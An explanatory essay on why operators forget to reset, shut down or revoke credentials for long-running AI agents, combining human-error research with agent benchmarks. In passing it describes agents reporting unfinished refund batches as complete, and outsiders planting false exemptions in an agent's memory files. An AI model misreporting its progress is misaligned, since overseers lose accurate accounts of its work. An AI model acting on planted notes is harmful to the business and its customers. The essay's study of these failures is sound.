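# Why people forget to shut down and reset long-running AI agents

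## Agents, resets and errors of omission

A long-running AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps, often for days or months, with little human input. From time to time, someone has to clear the text the agent has accumulated, delete the notes it keeps, take away its access to other systems or switch it off for good. People sometimes fail to do these things when they are due. Psychologists and safety engineers call this an omission and have studied it for decades in cockpits, hospitals and maintenance work. When the missed step is a shutdown, the agent keeps running because nobody switched it off, not because it resisted.

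### A support agent with its own account

Suppose an online retailer has run a support agent since the spring. The agent reads incoming email, looks up orders, issues refunds below a limit and passes everything else to staff. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In this case, the model reads a message, queries the order database, reads the result and chooses its next step. The retailer has given the agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than an employee. To use the account, the agent presents credentials, which are keys, tokens or passwords that give access to a system. This agent has a token for the mailbox and a key for the order system.

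The agent's context is all the text the model works from when it acts: its instructions, the customers' messages and the results of its queries. The context grows with every step, but a model can only process a limited amount of text. Software therefore occasionally replaces the older part with a summary so that the same session can continue. Engineers call this compaction.

Persistent memory is kept outside the context, in files that the agent writes and rereads in later sessions. The retailer's agent might record there that one courier's tracking page is unreliable at weekends. A handoff note is narrower, giving a fresh session the current state of the work and the next steps. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to compact their own contexts, includes a prompt for this kind of text, which should cover progress and decisions so far, constraints, remaining work, and any data the next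 agent will need.

The retailer is invented, but agents like this exist. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes one that a single operator ran for 23 days. It sent and received email and kept ten separate stores of records that survived restarts.

### Four interventions

Staff at the retailer might mean several things by "resetting" the agent. A reset ends the agent's session and starts a new one. It may clear only the context, or also the memory files or the folders and programs that the agent works with. Shutting the agent down and removing its access are separate actions.

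| Intervention | What it removes | What survives it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The running process | Memory files, credentials, logs | Once, at retirement |
| Context clearing | The conversation and tool results in the current session | Persistent memory, any handoff note, credentials | On a schedule, from hourly to weekly |
| Memory wiping | The files the agent rereads | The current context, credentials, backups | At retirement, and sometimes in between |
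| Credential revocation | Access through one key or token | The process, its context and memory, any other keys | At retirement, and whenever a new key replaces an old one |

Stopping an agent's process may not shut the agent down for good or reset it. In Springdrift, supervising software restarts components that crash, and over the 23 days it handled 714 model timeouts and several crashes without the operator's help. The system also reloads up to 30 days of stored records at startup. To shut the agent down, an operator would have to stop the supervisor too, and a restart alone would leave the agent's memory largely unchanged.

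Context clearing is the most regular of the four. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, starts a new session at four in the morning by default. A hosted agent called Kimi Claw does the same, and Kimi's *Memory loss & context* warns users that anything they have not saved to memory by then is gone. *Is this machine playing?*, a 2026 paper whose coding agents ran for tens of hours, used a much shorter cycle: *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a reset every hour, with a message five minutes beforehand telling the agent to update its memory files. In all of these systems software does the clearing. At the retailer it depends on a person. Every Monday at nine, the engineer on duty has the agent write a handoff note, ends the session and starts a new one. (Clearing has costs as well as benefits for the agent's work, so how often to do it is a separate question.)

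Memory wiping has no such natural schedule. The retailer would do it when it retired the agent, or earlier if the notes turned out to contain errors or customers' personal details. If the engineer deletes the files while the session is still running, the same material may remain in the context, and the agent can write it back. Springdrift deletes no records in normal operation and regularly commits its state to a version-control repository, so a complete wipe would have to delete the copies there too.

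Revoking a credential makes it invalid before it expires. This changes the system that accepts the credential, not the agent. If the retailer shuts down the agent but doesn't revoke its order-system key, anyone with a copy of the key can still use it. If it revokes the key but forgets to shut down the agent, the agent keeps running and its queries fail.

Some mechanisms work whether or not anyone remembers the step. An interlock, for example, blocks or ends operation unless a condition is met. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an example from a fuel depot. A tanker driver expects to load 4,500 litres into a compartment, but the overfill protection stops the flow at 3,400 without the driver having to notice anything. The driver can still defeat the protection by deciding that the probe is faulty and overriding it without checking.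 OpenClaw's "incognito" threads are a similar mechanism for agents. They expire 24 hours after creation, even if work is still in progress, and expiry stops that work and deletes the transcript.

### Why a due step goes undone

An omission is a required step that was not done, whatever the reason. Not every agent requires resets. Anthropic built context resets into its software for long coding tasks when the software used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work too early. It dropped the resets for Opus 4.5, which largely lacked that tendency, so someone who runs the later version without them has not omitted a step.

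The retailer has a written rule requiring a reset every Monday, but the reset does not take place on Monday 14 September. At least four different things could have happened that morning.

The engineer may have had a lapse, which is an omission caused by a failure of memory or attention. She meant to do the reset at nine, but a call about failed payments came in at 8:58, and when it ended she went on to her next job. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason describes how people return from an interruption believing they were further along than they were, and so leave out a step.

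Or she remembered, saw that the agent was halfway through a batch of refunds, and decided to leave it alone. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, defines a violation, which this is, as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure, and an error as an action or decision that nobody intended. A violation isn't necessarily wrong, and leaving the agent to finish may have been sensible.

She may also have believed that the reset was already done, perhaps because she was thinking of the previous Monday's. In *Remembrance of Things Future* (2010), the NASA psychologist Key Dismukes notes that people sometimes forget whether they have recently performed a periodic task, such as taking medication. Or she may have believed that this week did not need a reset, perhaps because she thought compaction had made it unnecessary. In Reason's scheme, a plan that fails because it was inadequate is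 a mistake, and the second belief fits that description well. The first is harder to classify, since it may come from a failure of memory.

Finally, it may have been nobody's job, in which case no individual forgot to do it. The rota that named a duty engineer ended in August, when two teams merged, and no one replaced it.

Springdrift's log is about as detailed as such records get. It covers every model call, tool use, safety decision and delegation, with the time each took, and the deployment produced 24,035 entries. If the retailer kept a similar log, it would show a session that began on 7 September and was still running on the 15th, with refunds and mailbox checks on either side of nine o'clock on the 14th and no reset between them. Those entries would be the same whether the engineer had forgotten, refused or misremembered, or had never had the job. An investigator could establish that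 there was an omission by comparing the log with the written schedule, but to find the reason she would need the rota, the phone records or the engineer's own account.

That account may not be reliable either. Mizuno, in *Prospective Memory for Future Intentions*, cites Wilkins and Baddeley's 1978 pill-taking study, in which participants remembered when they had carried out their intentions but were not always aware of when they had failed to. The retailer could help a little by asking engineers to record a reason whenever they skip a reset. An entry reading "skipped, refunds in progress" would identify that violation, but a blank would still fit all the other explanations, as well as a violation the engineer preferred not to record.

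The difference affects whether a reminder would help. A reminder at nine o'clock might well have helped the engineer who took the phone call. It would have done little for the one who had made up her mind, and in the case with no rota, there would have been nobody to send it to.

### Five stages of a remembered action

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intended action at the right later moment, and psychologists divide it into stages. *Prospective Memory*, a handbook chapter by Bayen, Rummel and colleagues, lists four: forming the intention, retaining it, initiating the action and executing it. *An investigation into prospective memory in children with developmental dyslexia* (Khan, 2014) describes a version that ends with an evaluation, in which the person remembers having acted and so does not act twice. Reason's list also ends with a check, but his is meant to catch a missed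 step. Together, these accounts give five points at which an intended action can fail.

Suppose the retailer retires its agent on a Thursday. The engineer shuts it down but leaves the order-system key valid because an accounts export still uses it. She plans to revoke the key on Monday, after the export finishes.

1. **Forming the intention.** She may never think of the key as something separate from the agent. Or she may form only a loose plan to "tidy up the access" and attach it to no particular moment.
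2. **Keeping it.** The plan has to last through a weekend of other concerns. Reason observes that an intention rarely vanishes without trace. More often a person is left with an uneasy sense of having something to do and no idea what.
3. **Recalling it at the right moment.** Monday comes, the export finishes, and nothing on her screen connects that event with the key. Asked at lunch what she had planned to do about the agent's access, she could answer at once.
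4. **Carrying it out.** She opens the administration page, an alert distracts her, and she closes the page again. Or she revokes the key next to it in the list.
5. **Checking that it was done.** She remembers opening the page and takes the job as finished.

Dismukes holds that people usually fail at the third point, since those who forget to act can typically still say what they had meant to do. The fifth point deserves more attention for credentials than it gets in the psychology literature, because an engineer can try the old key and see whether the system refuses it, while a person in everyday life often has only her memory to tell her whether she took a pill.

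The stages describe lapses best. They fit violations less well, because the person remembers the step and then decides not to do it. They also fit poorly when nobody is responsible for the step, because the sequence never starts.

### How far the evidence carries over

No published study appears to measure how often people forget to reset or retire an AI agent. Nearly everything known about this kind of forgetting comes from aviation, medicine, maintenance and psychology experiments, so applying it to agents relies on analogy.

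The analogy is fair because the engineer's Monday has all three features that Dismukes, in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, uses to define prospective memory: an intention to act later, a delay filled mostly with unrelated activity, and no explicit prompt when the time comes. His evidence from airlines suggests that competent people make such errors even in familiar work, and there is no apparent reason to expect software engineers to do better. Investigators found crew error to be a cause in 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001. In five of them, a crucial factor was that the pilots inadvertently left out a normal step they had performed on thousands of earlier flights.

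However, this figure is a share of accidents, not a rate of forgetting. It excludes flights on which a crew forgot something and landed safely. Airline work is also unusually well documented. Written procedures cover almost every action in a cockpit, so an observer can see when a crew departs from them. A company that has never written down when to clear its agent's context has no such standard, which makes its omissions hard to count.

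Laboratory studies can measure how often people forget, but their tasks differ greatly from the retailer's. Pupillo, Martinovic and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of negative affective states on the neurophysiological correlates*, asked 63 young adults to press the space bar whenever one of six memorised pictures appeared during another task, and each picture appeared seven times. In the standard design, according to Dismukes, five to ten minutes pass between the instructions and the first such cue. The retailer's reset happens once a week, and the revocation only once. Dismukes urges caution about this gap. In some laboratory experiments, telling people that the delayed task was important improved their performance, but doing so made no difference in a field study that asked people to make a phone call a week later.

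A forgotten step can also be harder to notice with an agent than with an aircraft. An aircraft with its flaps in the wrong position may fail to climb within seconds of leaving the ground. A support agent with a stale context keeps answering email, and an unrevoked key does nothing visible. Mizuno points out that people notice they have forgotten an intention only when forgetting it has visible consequences. If that holds for agents, the people who run them get less correction than pilots do, and omission rates from aviation would probably be too low for them.

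The analogy is weakest when no one is responsible for shutting down or resetting an agent. Research on memory begins with a person who intends to do something, and no one at the retailer had that intention after the rota ended in August. Evidence on that kind of omission has to come from records of who owns which accounts and tasks.

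## What a reset repairs in a running agent and what it costs

Nobody reset the retailer's agent on 14 September, and how much that matters depends on what a reset would have cleared. An agent's mistakes can be in its context, in the variables and files of its working environment, or in its persistent memory, and a reset removes only those in the part it clears. It also removes the correct work in that part, which the agent then has to redo or recover from a handoff note.

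### How a long session goes wrong

Suppose a customer's order ships in two parcels, and on Tuesday the agent records it as two orders. On Wednesday it calculates the customer's remaining refund allowance from that record. On Friday it refuses a refund the customer should have received. The agent may have applied the right rule on Friday to the wrong figure in its context, so someone who read only Friday's messages would not find the fault.

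A session can also deteriorate when its context contains no wrong figures. Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context fills. By Thursday the retailer's agent may have several hundred emails in its context, along with Monday's instruction to stop offering a certain courier, and it may start offering that courier again. Compaction makes room by summarizing the context, but the summary can leave out an instruction the agent needs for a later email.

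Some models start to wrap up early as the context nears what they treat as its limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". The retailer's agent might report a batch of sixty refunds as complete after processing only forty.

Agents sometimes idle as well. In *Is this machine playing?*, software prompted each agent to continue whenever it stopped. Some agents answered several of these prompts in a row with only a full stop. One laid out a spiral galaxy in blocks, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then sent several full stops. These agents had no assigned task, so the idling delayed no work. Their sessions were never more than an hour old, which suggests that a fresh context does not prevent idling.

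An agent may also write something false to its memory files and read it back in every later session. Clearing the context does not correct those files.

### How far accuracy falls

The best measurements of errors carried forward come from data analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 68 tasks built from notebooks published on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Each task is a series of requests, with an average of 33 per task and 2,225 across all tasks. The agent answers each series in one continuous session, in which its code and variables persist. A typical request relies on about three earlier ones, the furthest of which is 11 turns back on average.

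The five models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Gemini did best, with 48.45% of answers correct on average. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last, and it also depended on the kind of request.

| Request | What the agent has to do | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Set up something it will reuse, such as a group of customers | 44.4% |
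| Update | Change a definition from now on | 32.2% |
| Counterfactual | Try a different assumption for one answer only | 28.5% |
| Rollback | Return to an earlier version of the analysis | 22.2% |

Some of the 47-point fall would occur even if the agent worked as well at the end of the session as at the start, because errors compound. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a paper on testing agents over long tasks, proposes predicting an agent's overall success rate from its results on the separate stages. For a fixed sequence, the prediction is the product of the stages' success rates. An agent that gets each of ten stages right 95% of the time should complete all ten about 60% of the time. If it manages only 45%, the 15-point shortfall comes from the agent working less well over a long run. Xu and colleagues do not split their figure this way, so it is an upper bound on how much a long session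 degrades an agent's work.

Their analysis of the errors is more informative about resets. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sort 3,207 wrong answers by cause. People who relabelled 200 of these without seeing Codex's labels agreed with it in 81.5% of cases. Between 52% and 69% of the failures, depending on the model, came from the long sequence rather than ordinary mistakes in coding or reasoning. The most common were cascade errors, in which the current step is right but relies on an earlier result that is wrong. Less often, the agent had lost track of an earlier rule.

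The agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request in the late stages of a task than in the early stages. Xu and colleagues think the agents came to rely on results they already had and checked them less. If so, an error from early in the week becomes more influential and less likely to be noticed.

### Clearing the working environment once

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a reset would help. They used only GPT-5.4 and left out five tasks on which it had answered at most one request correctly. In each remaining task they cleared the code environment once, at turn 2, 4, 6 or 15. Their rule for choosing the turn gives 15 for a task of average length. The agent lost its variables and intermediate results but kept the whole conversation, so it could recompute what it needed. This is almost the reverse of the retailer's Monday reset, which clears the conversation and keeps the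 files.

Xu and colleagues compared accuracy after the reset with accuracy on the same requests in a run without one, and grouped the tasks by how well the run without a reset had scored. The reset helped slightly where that run had scored below 30% or between 30% and 70%, and did substantial harm where it had scored above 70%. They explain this as a trade-off between recovery and continuity. Clearing the environment removes bad results from a run that has gone wrong and forces the agent to rebuild from the requests, but it also removes good results from a run that is going well, and the agent may not rebuild them correctly.

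That explanation is plausible, but the grouping alone could produce some of the same pattern. A run that scored badly partly through bad luck will tend to do better on a second attempt at the same requests, with or without a reset, and a lucky run will tend to do worse. Chance more easily explains the slight gain in weak runs than the substantial loss in strong ones. Running every task twice without a reset would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

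Even taken at face value, the result is a problem for fixed reset schedules. At nine on Monday the retailer's engineer must reset her agent's session without knowing whether it is weak or strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reset adds three points of accuracy to a weak session and takes fifteen from a strong one. Monday resets would then raise average accuracy only if weak sessions outnumbered strong ones by more than five to one. An engineer who checks twenty recent refunds, finds them all correct and leaves the session alone breaks the rule but may avoid a loss of accuracy. Software could also run the check and trigger the reset only when the results are poor.

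### A fresh context or a summary

In Anthropic's software for long coding tasks, a reset cleared the agent's conversation but kept its files. When the context filled up, the software could either compact it or reset the agent with a handoff note.

Compaction, which summarises a session's history, did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, because the session still did not have a clean start. Resets solved this, and Anthropic came to regard them as essential. It dropped them for Opus 4.5, and the software then ran each project as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

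Resets also made the software more complicated, used more tokens (the units in which models process text, and by which providers usually charge) and added delay to every run. The larger risk is an error or omission in the handoff note. If the retailer's agent leaves a half-finished refund out of its note on Monday morning, the new session may never complete it, or may pay it again when the customer writes back. The agent also writes the note from the context that the reset is about to clear. If it has counted one order as two, it will probably write down two orders, and the new session won't have the earlier context that might have revealed the mistake.

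This evidence comes from Anthropic's account of its own testing, which doesn't give separate scores for compaction and resets. The later version may have worked without resets partly because Anthropic also rebuilt other parts of the software around the time it changed models, adding one agent to plan the work and another to test the result. Still, the account is direct evidence that one model can need resets when its successor doesn't. The account is also about coding, where a project's files hold much of the state that a new session needs. A support agent's unfinished work is more likely to be in its conversations.

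### Drift that returns within minutes

A weekly reset also assumes that trouble builds up over the week. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that persona drift, a shift in the manner of a model's answers, does not follow this pattern. A model asked about its favourite programming language in a new chat may reply that it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it may answer that it prefers Python.

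The researchers used 57 real sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, donated by 29 people. To measure drift at some point in a session, they copied the context up to that point, asked a question in the copy, and then discarded it so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. Another model scored each answer from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Drift is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

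In a comparison of 23 models on a single session of 9,643 steps, 17 shifted by at least 0.30 points. The shifts varied widely even among models from the same company. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 shifted by 0.83 points, while its Opus 4.1 barely shifted.

For the full set of 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues concentrated on far fewer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 5. Drift was already present at the first checkpoint in a session and declined a little afterwards. Compaction made almost no difference. The average change across 169 compactions was 0.03 points, well within the 0.08 margin they had set in advance for treating two scores as equivalent. In a separate test of the early steps, some models drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps.

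A full reset would presumably restore the original manner, since filler text did not cause the shift, but the benefit would be brief. If the retailer's agent takes five steps to handle an email, a model that drifts within fifty steps would do so after ten emails. A reset at nine on Monday could wear off by ten, and the agent would then behave for the rest of the week much as if the engineer had forgotten to reset it. Resetting daily instead of weekly would add only a few more such hours, so a fixed schedule is a poor way to correct this fault.

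Ding and colleagues brought scores close to the maximum on nearly all the models without a restart. They inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it the expected format. The interruption may matter more than the reminder's content, because an exchange with the same structure but no reminder about identity worked as well on a set of strict formatting tasks.

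The drift's effect on users is less certain. In chats without tools, several models broke an instruction to give one command and nothing else, or wrote far longer answers than they did after filler. When agents continued a coding task with tools, they filled in the details of the next tool call more accurately after the real session than after an unrelated session of the same length. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the file paths, error messages and code in the context, all of which a reset would remove. The advantage is not firmly established, because it remained statistically significant for only one of three models when they counted missing and unreadable calls as failures.

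The size of the drift also depends on which model does the scoring. Across all the sessions, the main judge's scores showed a drift of 0.165 points on the three-point scale, but scores from five judge models differed even on its direction, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. The finding that compaction changes little also relies on the main judge's scores. Evidence that needs no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases and the length of replies, does point to a real change in how models answer. Still, a weekly reset would be hard to justify based on a 0.165-point shift in tone.

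### False notes in persistent memory

Memory files are meant to survive a reset, so any false notes in them survive too. In *Is this machine playing?*, thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours on a simulated island. Every hour, the agent was reset and the island returned to its starting state. Each agent's own files included a log of past events and a file of facts and techniques. Both grew steadily, and the agents seldom deleted anything.

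One agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed on the ground. It later tried from a greater height, succeeded, and then discovered that throwing the rock produced new building blocks. An agent that trusted the note would have missed both discoveries, and repeated context resets would not have corrected the note.

The researchers also edited the agents' memories. After the thirty hours, they gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. Agents with memories of the island generally beat agents that were new to it. Deleting a false entry improved performance, while deleting the description of a useful technique reduced performance on the task that needed it. Wiping the whole memory would have removed both, so a memory file involves the same tradeoff between recovery and continuity as Xu and colleagues' code environment.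 With a memory file, a person can get more of both by deleting one entry and keeping the rest.

The study offers less support for the hourly reset. All thirteen agents had the same schedule, so the comparison can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it. The study does show that agents can keep and use what they have learned through many resets if they write it down. However, the island world also restarted at the end of each hour, so nothing important was left unfinished, whereas the retailer's business with its customers carries over to Monday.

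Outsiders can also plant false entries in an agent's notes. Someone might message a support agent claiming that a particular customer is exempt from the refund limit. If the agent records the claim, it would apply the exemption in later sessions, after the message has left its context. The Monday reset would not help and might hide the cause, because it clears the message but keeps the note. To remove a planted entry, someone has to read the memory files, trace each doubtful note to its source and delete the bad ones while the session is stopped. That takes longer than a reset and is a separate task to remember.

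### When the model changes

The resets with the best support responded to a fault that someone had already seen. Anthropic's fresh contexts stopped Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, and deleting a false note made the island agents better at their tasks. Clearing a code environment may help a run that is already going badly, though the measured gain is small and partly open to doubt. None of these results shows that resetting a healthy agent every Monday improves its work, and the losses in Xu and colleagues' strongest runs are a reason to expect the opposite. (A company may have other reasons for a regular reset, such as keeping customers' details out of a context that no longer needs them.)

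A reset schedule also reflects the weaknesses of the model the agent used when someone wrote the schedule. Anthropic says that each part of the software around a model rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions can quickly go out of date. Newer models do not always need less upkeep. When Ding and colleagues extended their tests in September 2026, Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Fable 5.1 fell in between. A company that switched from GPT-6 to Opus 5 might have to start correcting drift it had never noticed, while one that switched the other way could stop correcting it.

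The retailer therefore has a reason to test its Monday rule whenever it changes models. Anthropic's engineer first tried to simplify the coding software by cutting a lot at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't easily tell which parts had mattered, so he then removed one part at a time. *Benchmarking the Residual* similarly recommends that testers write down the pass conditions before they start, then change only the history reset, keeping the environment, the information and the budget fixed.

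For the retailer, that could mean copying a week-old session and the order database on a Monday morning. The engineer resets one of the two copies, then gives both the same two hundred old emails and the same token allowance, with the handoff note counting toward the allowance. She compares the number of wrong refunds and repeats the test on a few other Mondays to check that the first result wasn't luck. If both copies make about the same number of wrong refunds, the retailer can drop the rule.

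## How people remember an action that is due later

If testing shows that the Monday reset is worth keeping, someone at the retailer still has to remember to do it at nine o'clock. Psychologists call this prospective memory and have studied it in laboratories, offices and cockpits. None of their studies involved people looking after AI agents, so any conclusion about the retailer's engineer is an inference from them.

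### Events, times and habits

Intentions differ in what makes them due. An event-based intention is due when something happens, as when the engineer plans to revoke a key once an export has finished. A time-based intention is due at a particular time or after an interval, as when someone plans to take cookies out of the oven in 20 minutes. People do habitual tasks so often that they stop forming a separate intention each time. Dismukes notes that a pilot doesn't need to arrive at work planning to lower the landing gear that day.

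Most experiments have used event-based tasks. *From episodic to habitual prospective memory*, a 2014 paper on how prospective memory tasks become habitual, could cite only a few studies of habitual tasks.

Time-based tasks seem to be harder than event-based ones. In his review, Dismukes describes a 1997 experiment by Sellen, Louie, Harris and Wilkins that compared the two in an office where people already wore electronic badges. In one week, participants had to press a button on the badge three times whenever they entered a shared work area. In another week, they had to do this at set times of day. They also pressed the button once whenever the task crossed their minds. They thought about the timed task more often but did worse at it. Dismukes suggests that they knew it was harder and were trying to compensate.

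In laboratory studies, people who must do something at a set time usually check the clock more often as that time approaches, and those who don't are more likely to miss it. Even so, some participants have looked at the clock and then forgotten to act seconds later.

The Monday reset is a timed task that repeats, but probably not often enough to become a true habit. Dismukes places even daily medication somewhere between a highly practised task and a one-off, and the retailer's reset happens only once a week. The engineer therefore has no event to prompt her and little habit to rely on.

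Everyday intentions are often vaguer than any of these types. Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Prospective Memory in Everyday Tasks* (2009), had eight people with graduate training in psychology record their intentions for a week. Of the 69 recorded, only three depended on a distinct event and five on an exact time. The largest group, 20 of them, had a broad window of time. The retailer's rule sets the reset for nine o'clock, but an engineer who thinks of it as a job for Monday morning has given herself a broad window, with no single moment when she would notice she was late.

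### Two routes to recall

*Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval* (McDaniel and Einstein, 2000) describes two ways an intention can come back to mind. A person can monitor, which means keeping the intention partly in mind and looking out for the signal to act. Or the person can get on with other work and rely on a cue, something noticed at the right moment that brings the intention back. Monitoring takes much more attention away from other work than recall from a cue does. In this account, called the multiprocess framework, people use both, and the balance depends on the task.

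The main evidence for monitoring is that people work more slowly when they have an intention to remember. Smith and colleagues asked participants to judge whether strings of letters were real words. When participants also had to watch for a few particular words and respond to them separately, they made these judgments more slowly, even when none of the particular words was on the screen. Smith concluded that nobody recalls an intention without some such readiness, though people may be unaware of it.

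Loft and Yeo (2007) studied moments when that readiness had lapsed. Just before some of the signals, participants were answering at full speed, which suggests that they had stopped monitoring. They still remembered to act if the signal and the action were related, as when the word "mouth" was the signal to say "wash". They forgot more often if the two were unrelated, as when the action was to say "table". *Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval*, a 2005 paper with five experiments, also reports a direct test in which people recalled intentions spontaneously. It finds that people differ in how much they rely on monitoring.

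Remembering an action when a cue appears still takes some attention. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes experiments by Harrison and colleagues in which people's memory for the action was not impaired by a moderately demanding second task, but was impaired when they had to generate random numbers, which is very demanding.

Psychologists also disagree about what the slowing means. Heathcote, Loft and Remington (2015) argue that people with an extra intention delay their answers to give themselves more time to notice the signal. *A Brief Introduction*, an overview from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, presents this as an alternative to the monitoring explanation. If this alternative is right, slower answers are poor evidence of how much attention monitoring takes. The experiments may also exaggerate monitoring. *Dual pathways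 to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) points out that laboratory settings tend to encourage monitoring, which can hide recall that would have happened without it.

Dismukes judged in 2010 that most of the evidence favoured the multiprocess framework, and that still seems fair. The dispute matters less for a weekly task, because people probably can't keep watch for seven days while doing other work. The closest evidence comes from Kvavilashvili and Fisher (2007), whose participants had to telephone the experimenters a week later and record in a diary each time they thought of the call. They thought of it eight to eleven times on average. Happening to see a telephone, a diary or a watch prompted many of these thoughts, while deliberate planning prompted few. Participants could not identify a trigger for between a quarter and a half of them.

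People who called at or near the right time thought about the call less often in midweek and most often on the last day. Those who called late recorded no such rise. Everyone eventually called, but keeping a diary may have reminded them of the task, and the retailer's engineer doesn't keep one.

Monitoring may take over near the end. Valdez and Bugg (2026), in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, describe people as watching more closely in settings where they expect the signal and relaxing elsewhere. The office study fits this description. When participants remembered the badge task, they had thought of it much more often in the last 30 seconds before they reached the shared area. When they forgot it, they showed no such increase before arriving, but often thought of it more just after they had left.

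### Seventy-five memory failures in the cockpit

Airline safety reports show which of these processes fail in practice. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations* (2003), read 1,299 reports, a random fifth of those that people in US airline operations sent to a voluntary safety scheme in 2001. They found memory errors in 105 reports, 75 by pilots and 30 by maintenance staff or air traffic controllers.

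Only one of the 75 pilot errors was a failure to recall information correctly. In that case, a crew remembered another crew's clearance instead of its own. The other 74 were failures of prospective memory, which Nowinski and colleagues sorted by the factor that seemed to have mattered most.

| Main factor | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cues | 27 (36%) | A crew lands without clearance because nothing prompted it to call the tower |
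| Failed monitoring | 19 (26%) | A first officer is looking for a switch as the aircraft climbs past its assigned altitude |
| Habit capture | 14 (19%) | A crew accepts a change of route, then flies the route it uses several times a week |
| Poorly formed intentions | 14 (19%) | A crew switches runways while taxiing but leaves the heading set for the old one |

Landings without clearance made up 13 of the 27 reports in the largest group. Normally the approach controller tells a crew to switch to the tower's frequency immediately. In these cases the controller told the crew to switch at a certain point on the approach. The instruction was easy to notice, but it came before the crew could act on it, and the point was much easier to miss. Most of the crews discovered the error only after landing, when they went to call ground control and found the radio still on the approach frequency.

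Habit capture happens when a person does the usual action instead of the one they intended. Each step of a practised routine prompts the next, so the usual action has strong cues, while the unusual one has few. People therefore find it hard to add a step to a routine, as well as to replace one. One flight crew left the gate early and forgot that maintenance staff still had to sign off an open item in the aircraft's logbook. Nothing in the normal departure sequence would have reminded them.

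A poorly formed intention has no link to anything the person will notice at the right time. One pilot tried to make such a link. The pilot turned on two pumps to use up about 800 pounds of fuel from the centre tank, and started a clock to estimate when to turn them off. The crew then discussed how high the aircraft could fly in moderate turbulence. When the pilot next looked up, the tank had just reached zero. The clock had been running, but it didn't attract attention when the 800 pounds were gone. Nowinski and colleagues think an alarm would have worked better, or a clock in an unusual place where the pilot could hardly overlook it.

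These figures don't show how often pilots forget, because reporting was voluntary and nobody can report an omission they never noticed. The four groups also overlap, and the researchers had to infer what went on in pilots' minds from short written accounts. But the near absence of ordinary forgetting is probably real, because pilots know their routine tasks extremely well and can look up most facts in the cockpit. The retailer's engineer is in a similar position. She knows how to reset the agent and could find the instructions if she didn't, so a better manual wouldn't help her much.

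The omissions behind the five airline accidents that Dismukes counted were just as ordinary. Two crews had not set the flaps and slats on the wings for takeoff. One had not turned on the heating that keeps ice from blocking the airspeed sensors, another had not switched a hydraulic pump to the setting that the landing gear needed, and the fifth had not armed the spoilers, panels that help an aircraft stop after landing.

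### Interruptions and short delays

The engineer who missed the reset on 14 September had taken a telephone call at 8:58. In an experiment that Dismukes summarises, Dodhia and Dismukes tested how well people return to a task after such an interruption. Participants answered blocks of questions like those in a college entrance test. Sometimes a different block suddenly replaced the one they were working on. After they finished it, the computer moved on to new questions, and they had to remember to press a key to return to the interrupted block. They remembered 48% of the time.

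A four-second blank screen at the start of the interruption raised the figure to 65%, and a written reminder to return, shown for the same four seconds, did no better. Changes at the end of the interruption helped more. A message announcing that it was over raised the figure to 90%, and a pause of 8 to 12 seconds before the next questions raised it to 88%. People apparently need either a sign that the interruption is over or a moment with nothing else to do.

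Air traffic control simulations give a different result. Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019), in *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, trained students to manage aircraft on a screen. When an aircraft left their sector it flashed, and they clicked on it and pressed the H key to hand it over. Once in each five-minute session, a message told them to press an arrow key instead of H when one particular aircraft flashed. Pressing H out of habit counted as forgetting. In half the sessions, they had to manage a second sector for 27 seconds between the message and the flash.

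The interruption had no measurable effect on how often the students forgot, in data from 70 students and about 2,000 handovers. Yet 70% of them named this task as the one the interruption had made hardest. Wilson and colleagues suggest that returning to the familiar display, with the aircraft still on it, led people to resume watching for it. In the question experiment, by contrast, the unfinished block had disappeared from the screen. An earlier simulation by Wilson and others is consistent with this explanation, as an interruption of the same length caused errors on a different postponed task that was due as soon as the interruption ended.

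Students forgot more often as the time between the message and the handover rose from 37 to 117 seconds. Having to remember the later action also made them worse at other work. They prevented 88% of conflicts between aircraft when they had nothing extra to remember, and 82% when the conflict overlapped with the wait.

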